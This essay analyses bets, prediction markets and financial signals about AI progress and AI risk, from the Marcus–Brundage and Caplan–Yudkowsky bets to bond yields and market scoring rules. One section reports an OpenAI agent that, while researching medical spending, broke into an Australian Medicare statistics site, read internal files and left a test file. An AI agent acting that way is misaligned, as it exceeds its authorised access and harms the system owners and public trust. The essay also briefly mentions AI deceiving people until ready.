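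In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. At that probability, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,300. That forecast is a poor guide to Brundage's chances in December 2026, after nearly two more years of progress. The bet still appears to be open, and neither man seems to have published a newer score for the ten tasks.

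### A crash measured by revenue

In May 2025 Remmelt Ellen, a critic who wants to restrict AI companies, bet Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025), Ellen stakes $5,000 against $25,000, an implied probability of 16.7%. He wins if at least two of three things happen:

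- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million
- Nvidia's revenue from data centres falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026

Ellen first put his chance of winning at about 25%, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500. Within two weeks he had lowered it to one in eight, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250, but he kept to the bet. Abramovitch put Ellen's chance at about 4%, mostly from the possibility that one of the companies might collapse through fraud or internal turmoil. The bet required two of the three conditions, which gave Abramovitch some protection against an accident at a single company.

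Revenues then grew far beyond the thresholds. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, eight times its threshold. By the end of that year its sales were running at about $20 billion a year, and Anthropic's at about $9 billion. At those rates OpenAI would pass its threshold for 2026 in 29 days and Anthropic in 16. Revenue already received would still count toward the year's total, so by about the end of January 2026 neither revenue condition could be met, even if both companies had then closed. The Nvidia condition was not enough by itself. When a forum commenter pointed this out in early 2026, Abramovitch replied that he had reached the same conclusion a month earlier and had asked Ellen for payment.

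The arithmetic supports his claim, but the result is only weak evidence about the crash Ellen feared. Ellen thought a crash by 2029 was likely and would most plausibly hit investment, while customers mostly kept paying for their subscriptions. In that case Ellen would have been right about the crash and still lost, because two of his three conditions measured what customers paid. He also accepted a deadline of 2026, three years earlier than the date in his forecast.

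The two men had considered measuring investment by venture capital deals, but these also depend on interest rates and tariffs. A low total for a company's next funding round could just mean that it had raised a small extra sum. A company might also avoid selling shares at a lower valuation, much as homeowners hold on to their houses in a slump. They settled on revenue because it was easier to verify.

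*AI bubble pops in 2026*, a prediction-market question, defines the event by share prices instead. It can resolve "yes" if there is a sustained fall of at least 20% in seven large technology stocks over three months. That comes closer to Ellen's concern, but the terms do not specify whether the fall is measured for the seven together or for each separately. If a fall had some other cause, the answer also depends on whether the media link it to an AI bubble.

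Ellen remarked that he had asked for high odds, and that this involved a trade-off. A low revenue threshold can cancel out generous odds. If he had thought a fall of one third in AI revenue was 30% likely and a fall of four fifths only 5% likely, he would have done better to stake $5,000 against $15,000 on the smaller fall than $5,000 against $25,000 on the larger one. His expected result would have been a gain of $1,000 on the first bet and a loss of $3,500 on the second.

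### Which systems count, and at what cost?

A company can have a powerful model for months before the public sees it, so the terms should specify whether an unreleased model counts. Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, a month before Alexander made his bet, and he needed the company's permission to run his prompts. When he claimed victory, he thought Imagen had probably been good enough to win the bet before he and Vitor agreed the terms. Surge's raters disagreed, but if he had been right, some Google employees could have known the answer in advance, and a bet with one of them would have been a clear case of adverse selection.

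Under the Marcus–Brundage terms, the result depends on whether suitable AI systems "exist", which seems to include unreleased ones, but the judges can hardly assess a system that a company keeps hidden. Barnett and Besiroglu required a public document for their benchmark results, which is easier to apply but lets companies choose what to publish. A fair compromise is to count a system if outsiders can use it by the deadline, or if an independent group has tested it under agreed conditions. This makes the bet depend partly on release decisions, so an employee who influences those decisions should not take part.

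Cost matters because a lab may be able to do something once, at enormous expense, that it could not do routinely. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task. The judges may decide that a task is feasible within the limit even if nobody has tried it, so that Brundage does not lose merely because a task has no commercial value. This is fair to him, but the judges would find it hard to estimate the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Marcus and Brundage also rule out using a completely separate system for each of the ten tasks, but they allow some tailoring and leave the judges to decide how much.

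Limiting the number of attempts also limits cost. The APPS milestone allowed one attempt per problem, while Alexander's test allowed ten, from which a human picked the best.

Barnett and Besiroglu excluded any benchmark score achieved with test questions in the training data. The rule is sensible, but outsiders can rarely inspect that data. A commenter later pointed to evidence that MATH questions had appeared in training data. If the two had refused to concede, they might have disputed a high score on that test, with neither side able to prove its case. Using new questions avoids most of this difficulty. Bettors can also plan for a faulty test by naming a replacement in advance, or by agreeing to drop the test and lower the number of passes required.

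### Early endings and tie-breaks

In three of the four bets, one side claimed victory or conceded early, each time on a different basis. Abramovitch asked for payment once no later event could change the result. Barnett conceded on the basis of a forecast. Alexander claimed victory based on pictures whose quality was disputed, although his terms required a test of the best model on a particular day.

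It makes sense to allow early payment when the result is certain or when the loser concedes, which they can do at any time. Otherwise, payment should wait. One of the people who beat Barnett and Besiroglu accepted the money early but kept the option to reverse the payment if events went the other way. That is generous, but it could leave a bet unsettled for years.

The deadline also needs an exact definition. If a model does the task on 30 December and its developer publishes the result in February, the terms should make clear whether that is in time. Another person interested in the 2030 bet wanted it cancelled if the major labs deliberately slowed AI development. Barnett's later bet with Sanders doesn't cover that case either.

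Naming an individual judge in advance has worked better than promising to find one later. Alexander and Vitor chose Gwern at the start, and he later settled their bet in a few sentences. Marcus and Brundage left their panel of judges to be agreed on later. Either could block a judge he expects to rule against him, so they would be wise to appoint the panel well before the end of 2027, while the result is less obvious.

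Barnett and Besiroglu had a worse way to settle disputes over the robot, which was to email the first author of the paper or video and ask whether the system met the conditions. A robot's developer knows it well but has a reason to exaggerate. Their rule for the training-run milestone was better. If there were two reasonable ways to adjust an old run's cost for falling prices, they would use the one more favourable to the other side. Since they had written the terms, this removed a reason to write them vaguely.

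Bettors can also borrow someone else's rules. *A bet for Samo Burja* offers $1,000 against $100 that artificial general intelligence will arrive within five years, and proposes to settle the bet by a Metaculus question. This saves work and lets people with no stake in the bet decide who won. But the bettors have to accept that question's definition of general intelligence, including any flaws. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that prediction-market traders have a slang word for someone who foresees events correctly but loses on a technicality in the rules.

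### Easy to judge or close to the dispute?

A criterion that is easy to judge can be too narrow to settle the disagreement. Suppose a developer gives a broad ability an 80% chance of arriving by the deadline, and a critic gives it 20%. They could ask a panel that reaches the right verdict 90% of the time. Or they could use a benchmark with a clear score. An AI with the ability would pass it 99% of the time, but an AI without the ability would also pass half the time, because it had learned a narrower skill.

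| What they bet on | Developer's chance of "yes" | Critic's chance of "yes" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability itself | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| The panel's verdict | 74% | 26% | 48 points |
| The benchmark | 89% | 60% | 29 points |

The gap in the last column is the original gap of 60 points times the difference between the chance of a "yes" if the ability arrives and the chance of a "yes" if it does not. For the panel that difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and for the benchmark it is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49. The two people's forecasts are therefore much closer together under the benchmark, which leaves them less to bet on, even though nobody can dispute the score. At even odds on the benchmark, both would want to bet on "yes".

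The benchmark result should also change fewer minds. A "yes" from the panel multiplies the critic's odds by nine, taking her from 20% to 69%, while a pass on the benchmark only doubles them, taking her to 33%. Barnett's case was similar. In 2023 he said that over two years his median date for AI doing very well in college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047. When someone urged him to shorten his timelines further because he had lost a bet against short timelines, he answered that impressive software could still take a long time to change the world, because of regulation or war, for example.

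The panel's advantage depends on its accuracy. If it were right only three times in four, the difference would fall to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, about as low as the benchmark's. A panel judging whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer may well be no more accurate than that. Its members may also have public opinions about AI, and the loser can always blame them.

Combining several tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. Barnett and Besiroglu had seven milestones, but four measured performance on exams or competitions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so a model that was good at one was likely to be good at the others. Requiring two of the seven therefore gave them little protection.

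Before the two sides agree on a criterion, the critic can say what she would believe if it produced a "yes". If she would say that the AI had merely learned the test, the criterion is too easy to settle what she disputes. The developer should likewise consider what they would believe after a "no". When neither a benchmark nor a panel satisfies both sides, they can split the stakes between two bets, one settled by the benchmark and one by the panel, and accept that each side may win one.

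## Can the two sides bet on AI incidents or on human extinction?

Developers and risk critics disagree most about harm, but a bet on harm is harder to settle than a bet on a benchmark. A bet on AI incidents can count only the harm that someone outside the company finds out about, and a person who bet that AI would kill everyone could not collect if they were right.

### Incidents nobody has reported yet

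Early on 19 June 2026 in Canberra (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked the agent, an AI system that works through a task on its own, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents that the government gave parliament in November. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then got some from the Medicare site. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and left a small test file on the server, but that a review had found no sign of access to patients' records.

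OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching through billions of past runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox for tips from the public, and staff noticed the email a day and a half later. The public heard about the breach on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

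Suppose a developer and a risk critic had bet in May on whether an AI agent would break into a government computer by the end of June. If they had settled in July, the developer would have collected the money in good faith, even though the critic was right. From mid-August, some OpenAI employees knew about the break-in. For four weeks they could have bet on it against anyone outside the company, and for two more weeks some Australian officials could have done the same.

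An employee with this kind of private information wants to take the risk critic's side of the bet. If he offers to bet that his own company will soon admit to an incident, nobody should accept. And if he has always been willing to bet against incidents and suddenly refuses, he may have learned of one.

Delay in disclosure matters more in a short bet. The table assumes that incidents happen at a steady rate, with a 40% chance of at least one in a year, and that each takes 97 days to become public, as the Medicare breach did.

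| Length of bet | Chance of an incident | Chance the public knows by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 23% | 11% |
| 1 year | 40% | 31% |
| 3 years | 78% | 75% |

If the bet ends after six months and counts only what is public by then, the critic's chance of winning is half what she thinks. The terms should therefore set one deadline for the incident and a later one for public confirmation. For example, the critic could win if an AI agent obtains non-public files from a government computer in 2027, without anyone telling it to break in, and the company or the government confirms this by the end of 2028. Only incidents that happen after both sides have agreed should count, so that the developer cannot already know of one. But if nothing happens, the developer has to wait an extra year to be paid.

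Waiting longer doesn't help with incidents that nobody discovers. If only half of them come to light, the critic's 40% chance for the year falls to about 23%, even with unlimited time. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back and looked. A company that looks less carefully will find fewer incidents, so a bet on each company's incident count could make the most careful one look the most dangerous. An employee who has bet against incidents also has a reason not to look, which is another case of the problem of control over outcomes.

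### Thresholds and reporting

The Medicare breach would count in a bet on unauthorised access to a government system but, by OpenAI's account, not in a bet on the exposure of patients' records. Bettors could set a much higher threshold, such as an accident that kills 100 people. Such an accident would be hard to hide, but investigators might still take years to decide whether the AI had caused it.

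A high threshold for what counts as an incident also reduces what each side can expect to gain from a bet. If the developer gives a deadly accident a 1% chance and the critic gives it 5%, each side expects to gain 2 cents per dollar of the combined stakes from a bet at an implied probability of 3%. For a lesser incident they might say 30% and 70%, and each would then expect to gain 20 cents from a bet at 50%. But the developer may well say afterwards that the lesser incident did no real harm.

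The bettors could use a public catalogue, such as the AI Incident Database, so that they don't have to judge each case themselves. That database collects cases largely from news reports, so it cannot list incidents that companies keep secret, and the number of entries depends partly on what journalists find interesting. A bet on whether one clearly described event appears in it is safer than a bet on the yearly total.

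Mandatory reporting would shorten part of the delay. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. If the same deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it did. But the California law mostly covers events that injure or kill people, and the state need not publish individual reports. A deadline that starts at discovery also wouldn't shorten the eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach. Information Age reports that Australia plans its own AI safety legislation for 2027.

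### American limits on contracts about violence and death

An American exchange cannot freely offer contracts on AI incidents or human extinction. The Commodity Exchange Act lets the CFTC block an event contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or any activity unlawful under federal or state law, if the agency decides the contract is contrary to the public interest. The CFTC approved a final rule on how it will use this power on 4 December 2026, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication. Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* reports that Senator Adam Schiff wants Congress to overturn it.

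The version proposed in June, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (CFTC, 2026), does not ban these contracts automatically. An exchange can list one, and the CFTC then has ten days to open a review and 90 days to finish it. Trading may continue during the review, so the CFTC's decision could close out positions people have already bought.

Under the proposal, a contract "involves" an activity if an event in that activity settles the contract. The CFTC's example, reported in The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*, is that a contract on whether an Islamic State attack kills more than ten civilians in Baghdad in a given month involves terrorism. A contract on an AI agent breaking into a government computer could involve unlawful activity, since hacking is usually a crime. But an exchange might argue that no one committed a crime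 if no one told the agent to break in. Deaths in an accident with an AI-controlled machine do not obviously fall under any of the named activities.

A bill to ban prediction market contracts tied to death, terrorism, assassination and war could settle that last case. The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it on 19 November, but the House of Representatives still has to vote for it. Schiff, the bill's main sponsor, said such contracts create "rampant opportunities for insider trading". Platforms also respond to public disapproval. Polymarket, for example, withdrew a market on the detonation of a nuclear weapon after criticism on social media.

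A contract on the response to harm, such as whether a government will require companies to report AI incidents, would probably be easier to list than one on the harm itself. It would be a weaker guide to how dangerous AI is, because governments can act without a disaster and fail to act after one. A developer and a critic who want to bet on harm will probably have to do so privately, and any private bet carries legal uncertainty.

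### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

A risk critic who bets on human extinction in the usual way can only lose, because she pays if people survive and nobody can pay her if they don't. To solve this, the other side pays first, and the critic repays a larger sum if people survive.

Bryan Caplan, who also bet Barnett that growth would not explode, made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human aims has ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). American prices have risen by more than a third since the bet began, so Yudkowsky would already owe more than $265.

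Under the bet's terms, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, so a catastrophe that killed 99% of people would not be enough for Yudkowsky to win. Caplan also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, but not if someone builds an AI and lets it loose. The world counts as surviving if everything appears normal, even if an AI might be deceiving everyone. Yudkowsky's debt passes to his main heir if the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

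Yudkowsky proposed the bet partly as a joke. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had never lost a public bet, so Yudkowsky wanted Caplan's record on the side of human survival. He commented under the announcement that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the probability. The $100 was also a small sum for either man.

### The break-even risk

The terms of such a bet imply a probability of extinction at which the critic breaks even. Suppose she receives *A* dollars now and repays *R* dollars, in today's prices, *T* years later. Let *r* be the yearly return above inflation that would make her equally happy to have money now or later if she were sure to survive. To her, *A* dollars now are then worth *A*(1 + *r*)ᵀ dollars *T* years later.

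If she gives extinction a probability *p*, she expects to repay (1 − *p*) × *R*. She breaks even when

(1 − *p*) × *R* = *A*(1 + *r*)ᵀ,

which gives

*p* = 1 − *A*(1 + *r*)ᵀ / *R*.

For Yudkowsky, *A* is $100, *R* is $200 and *T* is 13. At a real interest rate of 2%, $100 grows to $129 in that time, so the break-even risk is 1 − 129/200, or about 35%. The answer depends heavily on the interest rate:

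| Real interest rate | Value of $100 after 13 years | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $200 | 0% |

At an interest rate of about 5.5%, someone who saw no danger from AI would break even on Yudkowsky's side of the bet, because it would amount to a loan at that rate.

The formula assumes that the critic spends the money before any extinction. Suppose she instead puts the $100 in a safe investment at 2%. If the world survives, she has $129 and owes $200, a loss of $71. If it does not, both the investment and the debt are worthless. She therefore cannot gain, however likely extinction is.

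The same is true for the lender. If Caplan would otherwise have saved his $100 at 2%, the bet gives him $200 instead of $129 if the world survives, and he loses nothing if the world ends. He would gain from the bet even if he thought extinction was 60% likely. Caplan called it "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". His acceptance is therefore weak evidence of his view of AI, although he had made that view clear.

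The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 4% above inflation, he would have owed $167 instead of $200 if the world survived. The bank loan would have been the better choice however certain he was of doom. The bet makes financial sense for a risk critic only if other lenders would charge her more or refuse to lend. She may still want the publicity, which Sumner accepted as a good reason to bet.

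### Default and the value of money

The optimist pays first and so has to trust the pessimist to repay the money. Escrow cannot remove this risk, because a pessimist who had to deposit $200 to receive $100 would have less to spend before the predicted extinction. She could offer her house as security while still living in it, but that would make the bet even more like a mortgage.

With a 2% real return available elsewhere, Caplan can accept up to about a 35% chance of default. This equals the critic's break-even risk because both figures come from comparing $129 with $200. One commenter thought the value of the bet depended more on whether both sides would remember and bother to settle in 2030 than on interest rates or the end of the world. Another suggested that Yudkowsky's belief in the danger could make him less likely to repay. Someone who expects the world to end by 2030 has less reason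 to save for 2031.

A world that survives advanced AI may also be so rich that an extra dollar matters less, and adjusting for inflation does not correct for this. Suppose Yudkowsky expects a dollar in 2030 to be worth half as much to him as in an ordinary future. Repaying $200 would then feel like repaying $100, which is less than his break-even repayment of $129, so he could take the bet without believing in extinction.

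Caplan faced a related problem in a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who expects unprecedented change within 20 years. Bet On It's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* says Caplan will try to count production missing from official statistics, such as goods that AI systems build in space for no human customer. That protects Karnofsky if the economy becomes too strange for statisticians to measure. But this bet, too, is adjusted only for consumer prices, so the winnings might matter least in the future Karnofsky is betting on.

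### Later offers and refusals

In 2024, Vasco Grilo made a larger bet with Greg Colbourn, who expects AI to kill everyone soon. Grilo puts the yearly risk of human extinction at about one in ten million. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo paid Colbourn €10,000 immediately. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo €20,000, adjusted for American inflation, in January 2028. For Colbourn, this is like borrowing at about 20% a year above inflation. At a real interest rate of 2%, the bet breaks even if the risk of extinction by the end of 2027 is about 46%.

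The money went to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. Colbourn supports the group, so taking the bet does not show that he puts the risk above 46%. If he thinks €10,000 of campaigning now could help prevent extinction, he may be willing to repay twice as much even if he puts the risk much lower. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he said that the only loans he could get were backed by cryptocurrency and cost about 10% a year. That was cheaper than the bet, but the rate could rise, and he would have had to trust someone with his collateral. He also said that donations made trust easier, and that a bet with someone unconcerned about AI would send a stronger signal.

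Colbourn found such an opponent in 2026. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will owe Caplan $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 1 January 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) writes that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him since 2017. He thinks the new terms are much better for him because his money will double in less than four years instead of about thirteen. He also writes that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that anyone who took the view seriously would do so.

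His argument applies only to people who think extinction is both likely and close. For a four-year bet at double the money, the break-even risk is again about 46%. Expert estimates of extinction risk are rarely near that, even though they usually cover much longer periods. A critic who gives extinction a 10% chance by 2030 should refuse Caplan's terms.

She could accept other terms, but they would look much like an ordinary loan. If she puts the chance of extinction at 10%, the loan runs for four years and the real interest rate is 2%, she breaks even by repaying $120 for every $100 she receives. A safe investment would give the lender $108, so he gains at most $12 from her belief, and a 10% chance of default would cancel that gain. People would probably learn little about AI from such a bet. Borrowing heavily would also be reckless for her, because she thinks there is a 90% chance that she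 will have to repay the money.

The same method can work for a milestone that comes before any disaster. In one forum exchange, a person who expected fast progress offered to take $50,000 immediately and repay $75,000 if AI could not automate a typical senior software engineer's job by 2031. At his suggested interest rate of 4.5%, the break-even chance of the milestone is about 15%. The other person refused because $50,000 was a large part of his savings and he also expected AI to do most software engineering by then. Their main disagreement was about whether this would cause explosive economic growth, which the second person did not expect.

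Another proposal is for the risk critic to bet on something that would make survival more likely, such as a ban on new data centres. If she wins, she can expect to live long enough to spend the money. But such a bet tests her judgement of politics rather than of AI risk, since a developer who thinks AI is safe might also expect the ban to pass.

### Interest rates as evidence

If many people believed what Yudkowsky believes, ordinary loans would have terms like those of his bet. A 35% risk of extinction over 13 years is about 3.3% a year. A lender who would accept a 2% return if sure to survive would want about 5.5%, because otherwise he would do better to spend his money. Interest rates might therefore reflect what investors expect from AI, even if none of them bets on it.

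Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 post, *AGI and the EMH*, that real interest rates will rise if people expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, and saving is pointless for people who expect to die, so both want to borrow more and lend less. The initials stand for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect the information available to investors.

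In the simplest version of the model, each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about one point to the real interest rate. Each point of expected growth adds a number of points, often about two, that depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. But real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or the market was badly wrong.

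The market could be wrong because it is hard to profit from correcting it. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that a bet on short timelines ties up an investor's money until she is dead or too rich to care about it. She would do better to spend more, but no one person can spend enough to move interest rates. A comment published with *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, adds that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

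However, investors can profit if others come to share their worry or excitement before the AI arrives. If the real interest rate on a 30-year bond rises from 2% to 3%, a bond that pays everything at the end loses about 25% of its value. Someone who had sold such bonds short, by borrowing and selling them, could buy them back at the lower price and keep the difference while money was still useful. If other investors are convinced too late, the person who was right earns nothing, and long-term rates will have been a poor warning.

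Economists also disagree about how strongly interest rates follow growth. Earlier studies, many of them using shorter-term rates, found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow and his co-authors later found that countries with higher expected and actual growth tend to have higher medium-term real rates.

### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested for changes in investors' beliefs by examining US government bond yields around the release of new AI models. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at the current price. The first published results covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

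On average, yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls began before the release dates, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the models. To check that the falls were not due to chance, the economists compared the real release dates with random dates in the same year. They also dropped up to three releases at a time and controlled for other economic news, and the falls mostly remained.

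They then used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about the speed of AI progress from bad news. A release counted as good news if forecasters moved the expected date of general AI earlier around it. Yields fell significantly only around the good-news releases. Under the simple model, they should have risen, because faster progress makes both great wealth and extinction seem closer.

In the economists' own version of that model, the average release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.098 percentage points, or lowered expected yearly growth by about 0.049 percentage points. An extreme outcome could be extinction or an economy so rich that nobody lacks anything. After seeing a powerful new AI model, investors may have decided that both outcomes were less likely than they had feared or hoped.

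There are several other reasons why yields might fall even as growth expectations rise. AI profits may go mainly to wealthy people who save much of their income and want safe assets. AI may also shift wealth towards shareholders and leave the people who buy safe bonds expecting to be poorer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, proposes that AI could improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

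Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates all of these explanations. It compares releases of models that anyone can download with releases of models that stay under their developer's control. Yields fell around the closed releases, as before, but rose around the open ones. Investors may expect open and closed models to affect competition or safety differently, but the rise in yields could mean that they became either more hopeful or more fearful.

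The economist Tyler Cowen answered "No" to the question in the paper's title in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), while Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take the possibility seriously. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because if releases made investors think an extreme outcome less likely, they must have given it some chance beforehand, though that chance could have been small.

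The size of the effect is a reason for caution. If every fall in yields were permanent, 30 releases would have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9 percentage points in total, so that estimate must have started at 2.9% or higher. It seems more likely that other news reversed many of the falls, or that something besides fear and hope about AI caused part of them. The yields don't prove that investors see no danger, as a developer might claim, or that they are afraid, as a risk critic might.

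### Should risk critics short the market?

Cowen has challenged risk critics to bet against the stock market if they believe what they say. The most direct way is to sell shares short, but a short seller can lose far more than planned if prices rise. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options instead and keeping the rest of one's money in shares. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, so it pays off if the market falls below that price, and otherwise the owner loses only what the put cost. He recommends puts whose fixed price is far below the current market price, which are cheap because they pay off only in a crash.

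The journalist Tom Chivers, quoted in the post, objects to shorting. He expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea, and sees a smaller chance that it will kill everyone, which would make shorting pointless. Cowen replies that many of the bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which the owner of a put could sell it at a profit before everyone dies.

An example with invented prices shows how much the bet depends on this period. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a one-year put with a fixed price of 70 costs $1. A critic buys 5,000 of them for $5,000. If the index falls to 50, each put pays $20, and she gets $100,000. To break even on average, she needs at least a 5% chance of such a crash. If ordinary causes already make it 3% likely, AI disasters that leave her time to collect and use the money must add at least two percentage points.

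A critic who gives AI disaster a 10% chance in the coming year, and expects a market crash to precede half of such disasters, should buy the puts. Her $5,000 has an expected payout of $8,000, and she might value the money even more in a crisis, when she could spend it on preventing something worse. A critic who puts the yearly risk at 1% should not buy them on these assumptions, even if a crash preceded every disaster. Cowen's challenge is therefore much harder to answer for people who expect a disaster soon than for those who worry about a small or distant risk.

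Some risk critics told Cowen that human extinction would come as a complete surprise because an advanced AI could deceive people until it was ready. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he replies that they are predicting their own ideas will never persuade another investor. He asks why anyone should hold the view now if 20 more years of evidence will convince nobody else.

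This is a good question for someone who says that no evidence could appear in advance, but investors could come to believe in a sudden extinction without share prices falling relative to bonds. Andrews and Farboodi point out that if extinction makes every asset worthless, the relative price of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on what investors expect if they survive. Believing in a 10% risk of sudden extinction would give an investor no reason to swap shares for bonds, since neither would help afterwards. The fear would affect how much people save, and therefore interest rates. Share prices might even rise, because the AI systems that frighten people may also be very profitable.

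Many risk critics have bet on those profits. The newsletter Slow Boring says that people worried about AI have mostly given its author optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in Nvidia or options that pay if the whole market rises quickly. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* lists two common answers to Cowen: "we bought Nvidia" and the claim that markets cannot price an unforeseeable event.

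Cowen does not accept such purchases as a test, because someone can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on shares. Buying Nvidia shares is evidence of some confidence that AI will become powerful, and a capability sceptic might well have refused. But an enthusiastic developer would have bought the same shares, so the purchase is not evidence of whether the buyer expects AI to be dangerous.

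## What do public prediction markets and conditional markets add?

Share prices and bond yields respond to many things besides AI. In a prediction market, people can bet directly on the event that developers and critics dispute, and neither side has to find a willing opponent. But on Polymarket and Kalshi, adverse selection can drive outsiders away, because they lose money to better-informed traders. A sponsor can fix this by agreeing in advance to lose a limited sum.

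### How a subsidy works

Robin Hanson designed the best-known method, a "market scoring rule" that works with one trader or with many (*Combinatorial Information Market Design*, 2003). A program posts a probability, and anyone can change it. Once the outcome is known, whoever made a change receives the score of the new probability and pays the score of the old one. Hanson points out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) that a rational trader can expect to profit from this without anyone taking the other side.

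In the logarithmic version, the score is *b* times the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, where *b* is a sum of money the sponsor chooses. Traders don't need to think about scores. They buy "yes" and "no" contracts from the program, and each correct contract pays $1. If the program has sold *Y* "yes" contracts and *N* "no" contracts, its cost function is

*C* = *b* × ln(exp(*Y*/*b*) + exp(*N*/*b*)).

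A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The current price of "yes" is exp(*Y*/*b*) divided by the sum inside the brackets, so it starts at 50 cents and rises as people buy it.

Suppose *b* is $1,000 and a trader believes the chance is 80%. He buys 1,386 "yes" contracts, which costs him $916 and moves the price from 50 to 80 cents. If the event happens, he collects $1,386, a gain of $470; otherwise he loses the $916. As *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains, a trader's profit is the difference between two logarithmic scores, here 1,000 × ln(0.8/0.5) if the event happens and 1,000 × ln(0.2/0.5) if it does not. By his estimate, his expected gain is $193. It would be $167 if he moved the price only to 70 cents, and $148 if he moved it to 90 cents.

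The sponsor pays for these gains. On a yes-or-no question, the sponsor can lose at most *b* × ln 2, or $693, which happens if traders push the price all the way to the right answer. Extra traders do not raise this limit. If one person moves the price from 50% to 65% and another from 65% to 80%, they share the same $470. With *n* possible outcomes the limit is *b* × ln *n*, so eight outcomes would cost at most $2,079. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) proves that separate collateral for each outcome would grow in proportion to *n*.

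The subsidy also changes the earlier example, in which the developer and the critic both started at 30% and the developer offered a bet only after a favourable test. If a sponsor opens a market at 30%, the developer can expect to gain about $234 after a favourable test by moving the price to 63%. After an unfavourable test, he can expect to gain about $121 by moving it to 10%. He therefore has a reason to trade whatever the test shows, and the critic can learn the result from the price without risking anything. The sponsor loses $164 on average.

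These rewards are too small to pay for much research. To offer $10,000 instead of $193 for moving the price from 50% to 80%, the sponsor would have to set *b* at about $52,000 and risk losing $36,000. A developer and a critic could each cover half of that loss and leave the trading to other people.

### What people traded in 2026

By late April 2026, Polymarket's AI markets had a total volume of $563 million from about 417,000 traders, according to Struct's *Ai Markets*. Volume counts every trade, so it is much larger than the amount at stake at any one time.

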